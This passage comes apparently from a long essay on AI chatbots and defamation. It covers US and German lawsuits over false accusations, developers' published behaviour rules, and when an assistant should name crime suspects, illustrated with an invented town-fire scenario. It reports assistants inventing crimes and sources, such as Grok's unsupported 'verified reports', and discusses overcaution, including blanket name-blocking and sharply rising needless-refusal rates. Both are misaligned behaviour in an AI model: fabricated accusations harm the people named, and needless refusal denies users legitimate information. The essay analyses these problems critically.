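OpenAI had argued in a court filing that Riehl's use of ChatGPT did not amount to publication, because its terms present ChatGPT as a tool that assists its users. Cason ruled on three other grounds and did not decide that question. The argument is ambitious because it fits a user who rewrites an essay ChatGPT has drafted better than one who asks who set a fire, who wants an answer and has nothing to add to it.

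Riehl was close to an ideal reader for OpenAI's defense because he had a court document to check and had seen ChatGPT invent things before. A Port Ellery resident who asks about the fire has no such document and may never have seen ChatGPT make anything up. The ruling on fault applies more broadly, because it would have defeated Walters even if Riehl had believed every word. But it rested partly on unchallenged testimony. A private person whose own expert could identify a cheap safeguard that the company had left out would have a stronger case for negligence.

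### Starbuck v. Google: warnings that came first

Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta over other AI falsehoods before he sued Google, and the Meta case settled, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025). His complaint against Google lists 22 answers from its AI products, dated August to October 2025. He alleges that the answers included claims that he had sexually assaulted a minor, been convicted of assault and shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of these claims are true.

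Starbuck had complained long before the first of the 22 answers, which came on August 14, 2025. In December 2023 he posted on X that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, was linking him to a white supremacist, and he tagged Google's chief executive. An employee began corresponding with him, and in February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. His lawsuit also relies on two letters that reached Google's legal department, dated July 31 and August 12, 2025.

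On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage a court must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and in Delaware the case can proceed if he could conceivably win. Adams had not seen the letters, but it was possible that they identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible for policing the AI's answers, and that those people did nothing while they could have acted, which would be evidence of actual malice.

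Google objected that a letter to its lawyers doesn't prove what its engineers knew. Adams replied that creating and managing such products is a team effort, and she was not convinced that the team excluded the legal department. The posts about Bard are weaker evidence because they concerned other falsehoods and an older product. Adams still considered them, partly because Google had merged Bard into Gemini, its current assistant.

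Parts of Starbuck's case look much weaker than his letters. He says Google's AI generated statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to trust a machine that, by his own account, constantly produces falsehoods about him. Adams accepted that the AI's statements might be true, since nobody had yet examined the product, but she called the theory "sensational". The subtitle of *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) raises the question of what happens when a chatbot allegedly informs on its maker.

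A chatbot's statements about its own readership or bias should count for very little without other evidence. It can make up an exact number of readers as easily as a birthday, and its confession of bias may only reflect how the user phrased the question. Courts should be equally cautious about the invented sources that Starbuck says Google's AI cited. A reporter who makes up a source knows that he is lying, but a source made up by a model doesn't show what any employee knew.

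Starbuck also alleges that two people approached him about things Google's AI had told them. He will probably have to identify those people, which his lawyer conceded may be difficult. Google can raise its disclaimers again, since Adams ruled only that she couldn't tell which warnings these users had seen.

### Keene v. Google: a life sentence in a search result

James Keene went to prison for a drug conspiracy and agreed to work undercover there for the FBI to gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. A court later expunged Keene's conviction, and his memoir became the television series *Black Bird*.

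Keene alleges that in May and June 2025, people who searched for his net worth or asked whether he was still alive saw Google AI Overviews stating that he was serving life without parole. One also stated that he had murdered three women. The Overviews cited Wikipedia, but the Wikipedia page did not contain these statements. As in Bernklau's case, the AI seems to have confused him with the subject of stories in which he appears, since many stories about a serial killer in prison mention Keene.

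On September 14, 2026, Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, let Keene proceed over three of four Overviews. The claim over the fourth, which said that he "was convicted of drug trafficking", did not proceed, presumably because the statement was too close to his actual guilty plea. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the ruling at length.

Google argued that its Overviews come with a warning about mistakes and are only starting points for research. Durkin couldn't consider the warning yet, because Keene disputes that it appeared. Durkin rejected the comparison with Walters because Riehl had chosen to use a chatbot, knew that it made things up and had received several signs that its answer was false, whereas someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google is looking for facts.

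Google also pointed out that readers could have clicked through to Wikipedia and found the truth. Durkin thought the citation made matters worse, because it suggested that the Overview was summarizing verifiable facts and that readers didn't need to check them. Durkin's reasoning is a problem for any rule that only requires an assistant to show a source.

The federal standard for letting a case proceed is somewhat stricter than Delaware's, so Durkin's ruling is a slightly better sign for plaintiffs than Adams', though Durkin did not find that Google defamed anyone.

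Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the suit now also covers Overviews from June to September 2026, including one that again said he was serving a life sentence and another that called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". He says that he told Google about the errors three times in 2025 and that it apologized privately. Those warnings matter a great deal to his case because the court treats him as a limited public figure, who has to prove actual malice. He is asking for at least $250 million in general damages, although the first page of the complaint lists the amount at stake as at least $2.5 million.

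Google faces a similar claim in Minnesota. LTL LED, a solar company that trades as Wolf River, alleges that an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued it. Four of its officers are also suing because some Overviews named them. According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, the complaint says that none of the cited sites had reported such a lawsuit.

### The Munich ruling: Google's own words

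German courts have gone further than American ones. Google's autocomplete suggested the word "scam" to users searching for the Munich publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond. When users searched with that word, an AI Overview began "Yes, [company] is known for dubious business practices" and described subscription traps and poor customer service, according to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*. The AI had confused the publishers with other companies, and none of the linked pages made the connection. The publishers sent Google a cease-and-desist letter and went to court when it did not correct the statements.

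The Munich I Regional Court granted a preliminary injunction against Google, which the press reported in June 2026. The court rejected Google's argument that the content was not its own and found the company directly responsible. Moody (2026) explains in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* that an ordinary search result points to what someone else has written, while an Overview rewrites and evaluates the material and makes statements that appear nowhere else. The court also saw no need to give AI summaries the allowances that search engines get, to judge by the headline of Belanger (2026), *Nobody needs AI to search the Internet, court says*.

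Direct responsibility matters because a company that publishes its own false statement can't wait for a complaint before acting, while German law usually lets search engines do so. Google normally has to act against a harmful search result only after someone alerts it to a clear violation. The BGH, Germany's highest civil court, applied a similar rule to autocomplete suggestions in 2013.

The publishers also had an easier task than Keene or Starbuck. To get an injunction in Germany, they had to prove only that the statements were unlawful and might recur. They didn't have to prove that anyone at Google was at fault, though claims for damages do require that. American judges very rarely order a defendant to stop saying something before a final judgment, because they regard that as censorship in advance.

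Google contests the ruling (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*) and in early July was still planning to appeal (UTS, 2026). The BGH cannot hear disputes over preliminary injunctions, so it could decide the question only in a full lawsuit. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, thinks the reasoning could extend to every AI answer engine if it holds. The reasoning does not seem specific to search, since a chatbot that answers from web pages also rewrites them in its own words.

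### Has anyone won damages?

No American court had awarded damages in a defamation case over a chatbot by October 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. The 2026 rulings for Starbuck and Keene also awarded no damages. Volokh had counted nine chatbot defamation lawsuits in US courts by June 2026.

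| Case | Alleged false claim | Where it stands | Has a court found the company liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | Embezzlement | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 | No |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | Sexual assault, a shooting and other crimes | Survived a motion to dismiss, July 2026 | Not decided |
| Keene v. Google, Illinois | A life sentence for murder | Partly survived a motion to dismiss, September 2026; amended complaint in October | Not decided |
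| LTL LED v. Google, Minnesota | A lawsuit by the attorney general | Pending | Not decided |
| Grybniak's suits against Google and X | A court finding of fraud | Filed by June 2026 | Not decided |
| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | Scams and subscription traps | Preliminary injunction, 2026; Google plans to appeal | Yes, provisionally |

### Would liability make assistants more careful or just quieter?

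Volokh has argued since 2023 that AI companies should sometimes be liable for defamation. His article *Large Libel Models?* proposes two grounds, notice and negligent design. Under the notice theory, if Lanyon tells a company that its assistant is falsely calling him an arsonist, and the company does nothing to block the claim, it knows the statement is false and has arguably published it with actual malice. Negligent design mainly helps private people. A company might be negligent if it left out a reasonable safeguard, such as checking that a newspaper article the assistant quotes exists.

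Neither ground would make a developer liable for every mistake. Under the first, Lanyon would have a claim only over the repetition of the mistake, not the original. That is a serious gap after a shooting, when a false name can do most of its damage within hours. The second ground, negligent design, could cover the original mistake, but Lanyon would need expensive experts to show what a reasonable developer would have built.

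The main worry about holding companies liable is that they will respond by saying less. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that answer engines will become cautious and stop naming businesses whose identity is ambiguous. Companies have an incentive to do this, since nobody can sue for libel over an answer that names no one. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT described him as a criminal in a bribery scandal, when he had been the whistleblower. The block stopped the false accusation, but it also kept users from learning what Hood had done, and it applied to anyone else called Brian Hood.

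People can also abuse notice. A minister under investigation for taking bribes could write to an AI company and claim that every accurate report of the investigation is false. A newspaper would ask its reporter, but an AI company has none, so its easiest response would be to block the minister's name.

The danger is smaller if liability depends on whether the sources support the statement. In the Keene, LTL LED and Munich cases, the plaintiffs say that the linked pages did not contain the accusation. A company can test for that without investigating the crime, and it can remove the unsupported sentence while keeping the person's name and the accurate reports. This rule would not help Vollmer, whom the forum did accuse. But it would give developers a reason to fix the errors that their products introduce, and users would lose very little.

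### What each ruling rewards

After Walters, OpenAI's best protection is a user who knows that the answer may be wrong. AEI, an American think tank, rightly argues that this encourages companies to be open about their products' flaws. A specific warning such as "I can't open that document" is useful to anyone who reads it. But adding another general warning is cheaper than removing errors, and both count in a developer's favor under the ruling.

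Keene's case gives developers reason to put less trust in small print. They gain more from comparing each summary with the page it cites before anyone sees it. Apologizing for an error without fixing it is also risky, because the apology shows that somebody at the company knew about the error.

Starbuck's case gives companies a reason to send complaints quickly to people who can change the product, and to record what those people did. Companies have less reason to look for false accusations that nobody has reported. If a company finds one and fails to stop it, a public figure who sues can show that the company knew the accusation was false, which would otherwise be hard to prove.

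The Munich court removed the advantage of not knowing, at least for injunctions. Google can comply by making its Overviews accurate, or by not showing one when a search combines a name with an accusation. If someone in Munich searched for "Piers Lanyon arson", Google's safest response would be a list of links to the articles he wrote.

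## When is it better to refuse than to give a name?

A cautious developer might have its assistant refuse every question about a suspect, because an answer that doesn't identify anyone by name, description or context can't libel anyone. A refusal can be a bare "I can't help with that", or it can include an explanation and directions to official information. Either kind protects people like Piers Lanyon, the reporter whom an assistant might mistake for an arsonist. But refusals also do harm, some of it to innocent people.

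### What developers' own rules require

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) instructed the assistant that it "must not respond to requests for private or sensitive information about people", even if anyone could find the information online. What counts as private or sensitive depends partly on context. When a user asks about a public figure, the assistant should still give facts that are generally public and unlikely to cause harm. Neither users nor companies that build on OpenAI's models can override this ban.

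The examples under the rule are about contact details. The assistant should give out a mayor's office number but not her personal one, and it should list estate agents in Plano, Texas, but not the home addresses of a company's staff. Refusing to give the office number on privacy grounds counts as a violation. None of the examples involves a suspect, and the rule's wording doesn't settle how to treat one. If police arrest Corin Tasker over the boatyard fire, English courts will generally treat the arrest as private until he is charged, while American newspapers will print it the same day. The rule's words about information being online help him a little, because an assistant can't justify giving his name just by pointing to the Port Ellery Beacon.

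The same version has an exception for text that users supply themselves. If someone pastes in the Beacon's article and asks for a translation, the assistant can translate all of it, including the private details, because the user already has them. That seems sensible, since leaving Tasker's name out of the translation wouldn't hide it from anyone. The exception doesn't apply if the user provides only a link.

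On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don’t explicitly address", which describes most questions about suspects. One value is honesty, including about what the model is uncertain of. Another is care, which means attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Tasker is affected even though he isn't part of the conversation. But professional norms differ on whether to name him, since an AP reporter would and a Dutch reporter would write "Corin T."

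*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post, compares the two versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An earlier update, in August 2026, may help more with suspects. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". A user who asks why Michael Mallinson shot Charlie Kirk is relying on such a premise.

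Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for its Claude models. In *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic describes high standards of honesty and "nuanced reasoning" about the values at stake when Claude tries to avoid harm. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* lists calibration among the document's parts of honesty, meaning being no more and no less confident than the evidence justifies. *Claude’s Constitution* also treats excessive caution as just as real a risk as harm or dishonesty.

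These are reasonable values, but calibration won't protect Edda Vollmer, the yard's owner, from the forum users who accuse her. An assistant that puts the chance of her guilt at 5% may be perfectly calibrated, but the user will still think of her as a possible killer. Honesty limits how an assistant may talk about her, but it doesn't determine whether the assistant should mention her at all.

Published rules describe how a model is meant to behave, and its actual behaviour may differ. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target for its models' behaviour, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company's admission that models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Somebody has to test a model to learn what it does when asked about a private person.

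### Testing a model on private people

*Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two checks that developers ran by hand before releasing Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They imagined a user who looks up a real person and gets damaging information that is partly wrong. In one check, testers used a two-stage prompt to see whether the model would go along with a lawsuit that didn't exist. In the other, they looked for answers about private people that were accurate enough to identify someone but wrong about the person's life.

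The testers worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian (in Cyrillic script). They included Serbian as a "low-resource" language, one with relatively little text for a model to learn from.

Results varied a lot between languages and between names. The model refused to write about the private person in the vast majority of cases. When it did write something, it added disclaimers or was too vague for readers to connect the answer with a real person. It almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in Serbian. Xu and colleagues judged these results better than those of other commonly used open models and did not delay the release.

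The models also did worse in Serbian on other topics. They consistently warned users about harmful health advice in the other four languages but not in Serbian, and they refused fewer questions about weapons of mass destruction in Serbian. Someone who asks in Serbian about a neighbour in Zurich might therefore get an accusation that the same model would have refused to make in German, and the neighbour may not be able to read it.

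The report gives no counts for the defamation test, so the Serbian failures could be a few or most of the attempts. The refusals are also less impressive than they look. On a set of difficult questions designed to reveal needless refusals, the smaller Apertus model refused 3.6% after the first stage of fine-tuning and 81.5% in its final version. The larger model's rate rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Some of those questions deserve a refusal, so Xu and colleagues regard only the trend as meaningful. A model that has become so much more willing to refuse will turn down more questions about private people, whether or not it has learned to recognize the dangerous ones.

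### How sure must an assistant be?

Some simple arithmetic helps to show when a refusal is better than a name. Let B be the benefit of giving a user the right name and H the harm of giving a wrong one. Suppose for now that refusing is worth nothing either way. If the probability that the name is right is p, naming someone is worth, on average,

pB − (1 − p)H.

The expected value of naming a suspect is greater than zero only if p, the probability that the name is correct, is greater than H/(H + B), where H is the harm of a wrong name and B is the benefit of a correct one. The more harmful a mistake is compared with the benefit of a correct answer, the surer the assistant has to be before naming someone.

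| Harm of a wrong name, compared with the benefit of a right one | The assistant must be surer than |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times as great | 90% |
| 99 times as great | 99% |
| 999 times as great | 99.9% |

The penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for wrong answers in tests follow the same arithmetic.

Nobody knows the true ratio of the harm from a false accusation to the benefit from a correct one, but Rebecca Scofield's case allows a crude estimate. The jury awarded her $2.5 million, excluding punitive damages, for accusations that drew millions of views, so each view did roughly a dollar's worth of harm or less. A curious stranger who learns a killer's name a few days early gains very little, perhaps a cent's worth. A ratio of 99 to one is therefore at least plausible for ordinary curiosity, although a jury's award is a poor measure of what Scofield went through.

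A threshold of 99% is stricter than many people would demand of a jury. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read as a ratio, that gives a threshold of about 91%. A chatbot can reasonably be held to a higher standard than a court, because a jury that wrongly acquits may set a murderer free, while the police and the courts carry on as before if an assistant refuses to answer.

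The result also depends on which claim the assistant makes. About three quarters of the Californian felony arrests that reached a court outcome in 2025 ended in conviction, so an assistant that knows only of Tasker's arrest can't be close to 99% sure that he set the fire. If the police have announced the arrest, the assistant can be 99% sure that they arrested him. But the formula leaves out the harm that a true report of an arrest can do to an innocent man.

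An assistant's confidence must also match its accuracy. Suppose it gives a name whenever it estimates a 99% chance of being right, but is right only 90% of the time. If H is 99B, each answer then does net harm of 9B on average. A developer could check the assistant's accuracy on old cases whose outcomes are now known, but would need many of them. Even 300 cases without a mistake would give only about 95% confidence that the true error rate was below 1%. The developer would need even more cases if several involved the same rumour, since one bad post can cause many errors at once.

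### When the name can wait, and when it can't

Suppose the Port Ellery police plan to name a suspect at six in the evening, and a user asks at two. A correct name would give the user the information only four hours early, which is much less valuable than revealing something that might otherwise stay secret. If this cuts B to a tenth of its value while H stays the same, the threshold rises from 99% to 99.9%. The assistant would do better to tell the user that an announcement is planned for six. An assistant is most likely to be wrong in the first hours after a crime, and a correct answer is often least useful then too.

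B could be many times larger if Tasker is armed and on the run, because his name might keep someone from opening the door to him. If B were as large as H, the assistant would need to be only a little more than 50% sure.

But danger also raises H. Someone who believes that a neighbour is an armed killer might shoot first, and police might arrive at the neighbour's house with guns drawn. If B and H both rise tenfold, the threshold doesn't change. A manhunt therefore doesn't justify guessing, but it makes passing on what the police have already announced much more important. Police who want the public's help will usually have published a name or a picture.

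### What a 2% error rate means for the person accused

An assistant that names the right person 98% of the time can still do more harm than good. If 100,000 people ask it who set a fire and it gives each of them a name, it makes 2,000 false accusations. If a false accusation does 99 times as much harm as a correct name does good (H = 99B), the false accusations do 198,000B of harm, while the correct names do 98,000B of good.

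Those 2,000 accusations could fall on 2,000 different people or all on the same one. If the assistant invents names at random, it accuses each stranger once, to a user who has probably never heard of them. If it mistakes the reporter, Piers Lanyon, for the suspect, it accuses Lanyon 2,000 times. An assistant misled by conflation or rumour tends to repeat the same wrong name.

The harm to Lanyon depends on where users live as well as how many are given his name. A thousand users on another continent may forget him by the next day, but he could lose his job if 20 people in Port Ellery get the same answer. Once enough of his neighbours have heard his name, they may also take each other's belief as confirmation.

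An average error rate of 2% can also include a short period in which the assistant is very unreliable. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 questions come in the first hour, and the assistant gets 40% of those wrong. It answers the other 95,000 correctly because the police have named someone by then. If the assistant refused to give names for the first hour, it would avoid all 2,000 false accusations and withhold only 3,000 correct answers.

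### What blanket refusal would cost

A developer could go much further and have its assistant withhold every suspect's name until a court gives its final verdict. This rule is easy to state and would have protected Mallinson, Scofield and the Brown University student, but it would be useless or harmful for other people.

After prosecutors charge Tasker, his name appears in public court records, and reporters use it every day. Suppose the night watchman's sister wants to attend the next hearing and asks an assistant when it is. She may need the defendant's name to find the case on the court's list. Refusing to give it makes the trial harder for her to follow and does almost nothing to protect Tasker.

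Some cases never reach a verdict. Wess Roley, the suspect in the Idaho shooting, was already dead when officials named him, so an assistant under this rule could never name him. It also could not discuss who Jack the Ripper might have been, even though everyone detectives suspected of those murders in 1888 died long ago.

Refusing to name any suspect also protects people in power when voters most need to know about them. If newspapers report evidence that a transport minister took bribes, the minister may win an election before there is a verdict, which may take years. Refusal would similarly protect a police officer who shoots an unarmed man.

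People who don't get an answer may also turn to a worse source. In Southport, the law kept the attacker's real name secret while an invented one spread to millions. A refusal can therefore do harm, which the assumption that it has zero value leaves out. If that harm is C, naming someone is better when p exceeds (H − C)/(H + B). With H at 99B and C at 10B, the threshold falls from 99% to 89%.

The size of C depends on what the user does next. Many people will wait for the news, and some will go to the forum where people accuse Vollmer. An assistant's answer can also be a worse source. In NewsGuard's audits, chatbots repeated more false claims as they stopped declining to answer. The developer can also reduce C without having the assistant name anyone. The assistant could tell the user that police have named nobody, that the forum's claim about Vollmer has no official support, and when the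 police expect to say more. The user would then have less reason to search the forum. Similarly, in OpenAI's privacy examples, the assistant declines to give the mayor's personal number but offers her office's.

### How a refusal can point to someone

Suppose a user asks about everyone who works at the boatyard, one by one. For most names, the assistant replies that it has found nothing to connect the person with the fire. For Tasker, it replies that it can't discuss him. The assistant hasn't accused him, but the user will conclude that it found something connecting him with the fire. Filters that block particular names can have the same effect.

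British police avoid this with their standard reply, "we neither confirm nor deny". An assistant could copy them and decline to discuss anyone on the list, but then it couldn't help Vollmer when a user repeats the forum's accusation. It would do better to answer every such question by reporting only what officials have announced, so the user learns nothing that isn't already public. Before any announcement, the reply about Tasker, Vollmer or Lanyon is that the police have named no one. After Tasker is charged, the reply about any of them is that the police have charged Tasker, which helps Vollmer and Lanyon.

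For this to work, a developer has to keep the assistant's private findings from affecting its reply. If the assistant has read a forum rumour about Vollmer and becomes noticeably more guarded when a user mentions her, it has leaked the rumour.

### Three kinds of refusal, five questions

An assistant could refuse to name a suspect in every unresolved case, only until police, prosecutors or a court have named the suspect on the record, or only when the suspect is a private person. The table applies each rule to the same five questions.

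| Question | Refuse until a final verdict | Refuse until official naming | Refuse for private persons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who burned down the boatyard?" (an hour after the fire, when only the forum has named anyone) | No name | No name | No name |
| "Who burned down the boatyard?" (after prosecutors charge Tasker) | No name | Tasker, as the man facing the charge | No name |
| "Who are the police looking for?" (after they name Tasker as an armed fugitive) | No name | Tasker, with the police warning | No name |
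| "Which minister do the papers accuse of taking bribes?" (before any official has named him) | No name | No name | The minister |
| "Did Edda Vollmer do it?" (after Tasker's charge) | Only that prosecutors have charged someone else | That prosecutors have charged Tasker, and no official has named Vollmer | Only that prosecutors have charged someone else |

All three rules give the right answer to the first question, where a wrong name is most likely. Even the strictest rule can also help Vollmer if the developer lets the assistant explain its refusal. The assistant can say that prosecutors have charged someone else without naming them, whereas a refusal with no explanation would leave the accusation against Vollmer uncorrected.

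The rule for private persons works badly for the fugitive because it withholds a name that the police are trying to spread. The assistant must also decide who is private, which can be difficult. Vollmer owns a business, and she might also sit on the town council. Hunter Kozak became briefly famous for asking Charlie Kirk a question. Only a person's position before the crime should count, because if attention afterward could make someone a public figure, the rule would stop protecting people just when a crowd had singled them out.

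Refusing until the authorities name a suspect works well for four of the five questions. It fails for the question about the minister, because police and prosecutors may be slow to investigate a member of their own government or may answer to him. Developers could fix this with an exception for officials who are accused of misconduct in office in reputable reporting. The exception wouldn't cover the minister's private life, or a footballer or an actor merely because they are famous.

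This rule also depends on officials being careful. Police sometimes name the wrong person, and in some countries they name critics of the government as terrorists. Richard Jewell suffered because investigators suspected him, and a formal FBI announcement would not have made him guilty. When officials name a suspect, the assistant has good reason to stop refusing, but it still has to attribute the accusation to them.

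### Exceptions make a rule harder to follow

A human editor could easily apply a rule such as "name no suspect before officials do, except in cases of misconduct in office", but models are known to have trouble with exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, together with written policies, and asked them to list every rule the chatbot had broken. The best model, GPT-5.5, got the list exactly right 54.0% of the time when the rules were independent of each other, and 35.3% of the time when some rules contained exceptions or applied only under certain conditions.

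One example resembles a request from a journalist. A user is collecting a named person's public social media posts, with a deadline approaching and an editor pressing for results. Under the policy, the basic rule doesn't apply in those circumstances, but another rule requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop until a lawyer has approved the work. The chatbot fails to say this, and the model checking the conversation has to identify both the exception to the first rule and the violation of the second.

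The scores are less alarming than they look, because the policies contain about 20 rules on average. A model that judged each rule correctly 97% of the time would get all 20 right only about 54% of the time. OpenAI has also released stronger models since then. But a rule about suspects would be one of many in a company's policy, and a 3% error rate on that rule alone would produce about 3,000 errors if 100,000 people asked about the same fire.

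Developers can make the task easier by writing rules that depend on facts an assistant can look up. For example, it can check a published statement to see whether the police have named Tasker. Deciding whether a report about a minister is strong enough takes judgment, so that exception should be narrow. Zhang and colleagues also found that models did better when the policy was more clearly organized. When the assistant can't tell whether an exception applies, it should normally withhold the name, because the user can ask again later, but Lanyon can't take back an accusation that a stranger has already read.

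## What source is good enough, and how should the answer be worded?

An assistant that names only people whom officials have named must still find the official statement in its search results and report it without implying that the suspect is guilty. Under a sourcing requirement, the assistant may give a name only if a specified kind of source supports it, and it must show the user that source.

### Five checks, in order

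Suppose a search about the boatyard fire in Port Ellery returns the name Corin Tasker. Before using it, the assistant should ask:

1. Have police, prosecutors or a court named him on the record?
2. Does the page it plans to cite contain the claim?
3. Is that page still current?
4. Is he the same Corin Tasker as the one in the other pages it is using?
5. What is his legal status today?

Checking first whether officials have named a suspect saves work, because most rumours fail that test. The assistant can then stop and tell the user that officials have named no one. For a public official accused of misconduct in office, the assistant needs strong independent reporting instead of official naming.

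The assistant has to open the cited page and find the sentence that supports the claim, since a headline or search preview can mislead. Grok's "verified reports" about Michael Mallinson would have failed this check because there was no page to open. The assistant should also check every other damaging statement in its answer. Officials had named Wess Roley, but nothing supported the knife attack that Grok added.

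The assistant needs to run a new search to check someone's status. It won't learn from the police chief's statement about Tasker's arrest that officers released him nine days later. It should search for his name together with words such as "released", "charged" and "cleared", and search again whenever another user asks.

### Which sources deserve the most trust

A source deserves more trust if its author has seen the evidence and faces consequences for getting it wrong. A prosecutor who files a charge has read the police file and must defend the charge before a judge, while an anonymous poster who names a suspect may have seen none of the evidence and can delete the post if the name is wrong.

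| Source, from strongest to weakest | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Court record | A charge, conviction or acquittal | A charge gives only the prosecution's side, and an old record may omit an appeal |
| On-the-record statement by police or prosecutors | An arrest, a charge or a search for someone | Officials may suspect the wrong person, or never announce his release |
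| News report quoting a named official | The same facts, second-hand | The reporter may shorten or misunderstand the statement |
| News report relying on unnamed officials | That someone close to the case is talking about him | Readers can't judge what the officials know or why they are talking |
| Named member of the public | What that person claims to have seen or done | People misremember, lie and even confess falsely |
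| Anonymous post | That a rumour exists | Anyone can invent one |

A confession is a weak source until someone has checked it. By 2020, 134 people had confessed to murdering Olof Palme, the Swedish prime minister shot in 1986, according to Åklagarmyndigheten's *Decision in the investigation into the murder of former Swedish prime minister* (2020). If only one person killed him, at least 133 of those confessions were false.

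A page that looks like a news report can also belong at the bottom of the table. After the Bondi Beach shooting in December 2025, Grok named a fictional "Edward Crabtree" as the bystander who had disarmed one of the gunmen. The Sydney Morning Herald's *Fake hero, wrong suspect* (2025) traces the story to a website registered on the day of the attack, with an address that resembled the name of a real news outlet, The Daily Aus. An assistant could catch this by checking a site's age before treating it as a newspaper.

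### Why three reports can be worth no more than one

When many pages give the same name, how much each one adds depends on whether it is independent of the others. Suppose a forum in Port Ellery names someone, and the odds that the name is right are 1 to 999, as if any of a thousand people were equally likely to have set the fire. A reporter then investigates separately and arrives at the same name. If such a report is 20 times as likely to appear when the name is right as when it is wrong, it multiplies the odds by 20. Each further independent report of this kind does the same.

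| What the assistant has found | Odds that the name is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The rumour alone | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| One independent report | 20 to 999 | 2% |
| Two independent reports | 400 to 999 | 29% |
| Three independent reports | 8,000 to 999 | 89% |
| Three copies of one report | 20 to 999 | 2% |

A copied report adds no evidence because it would exist whether or not the name was right. An assistant that mistook three copies of one report for three independent reports would put the probability that the name is right at 89% instead of 2%. Three independent reports would still fall short of a 99% threshold for naming someone, but a fourth would raise the probability to 99.4%. These figures assume that each independent report multiplies the odds that the name is right by 20. That factor is invented, and a careless report would deserve a much smaller one.

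Many reports are only partly independent. For example, two journalists may write their own articles after calling the same detective. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculated how much overlapping reports are worth in an artificial setting where each report was right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports if their errors were unrelated. As the errors became more closely linked, the three reports were worth 1.7 independent ones, then 1.3, and finally one when they were exact copies.

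Shao and colleagues also told models to count each source only once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all 744 cases where the errors were unrelated, which made their estimates worse because they discarded useful evidence. For accusations, this is the better mistake, since naming the wrong person usually does more harm than naming no one.

The models in that experiment could see which reports shared a source, but news articles often don't reveal this. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested software that compares the meaning of texts. The software rated independent reports of an event as nearly as similar to the original report as rewrites of that report were. Shared quotations are a better clue. If forty articles about Edda Vollmer contain the same remark from the same neighbour, the assistant should count them as one source.

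Without such a rule, repetition can outweigh a model's judgment of which sources are reliable. The models in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) generally preferred a government source to a social media account, but the preference reversed when the same account's claim appeared twice. Telling the models to pay attention to credibility and repetition reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. It would be safer for the developer to use software to group copies of a claim before the model sees them.

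### Richard Jewell: many sources for one suspicion

Richard Jewell was the security guard who found a bomb at the 1996 Atlanta Olympics and helped move people away. Ostrow (2000), in *Richard Jewell Case Study*, reconstructs how the Atlanta Journal-Constitution came to name him as a suspect three days later. A source told the reporter Kathy Scruggs that investigators suspected Jewell, and she promised not to use this unless she corroborated it independently. The next day a police officer told her the same thing. She asked how he knew, and he said people in the department were talking about it and "everybody knows it".

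Scruggs took this as the corroboration she needed. Her colleague Ron Martz then read the whole story to a federal source, who found nothing inaccurate in the parts he knew about. CNN read the article on air and soon confirmed most of it with its own sources. The FBI director later testified that more than 500 people in about ten other agencies had known Jewell's name before it became public.

The sources were right that the FBI suspected Jewell, and each one made that more certain. But they added almost no evidence that he had planted the bomb, because they were passing on the same suspicion. It had started when a former employer called the FBI, and grew when FBI profilers decided that Jewell resembled someone who would stage a crisis to become a hero. By the time the article appeared, investigators had nearly ruled out that he had made the warning call to the police, but the article said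 only that they were comparing his voice with the caller's.

No official had named Jewell on the record, so an assistant that followed the five checks would not have named him that day. If a user had asked about him directly, it could have said that the FBI had not publicly called him a suspect. Once he had spoken to reporters, it could have added that he denied involvement.

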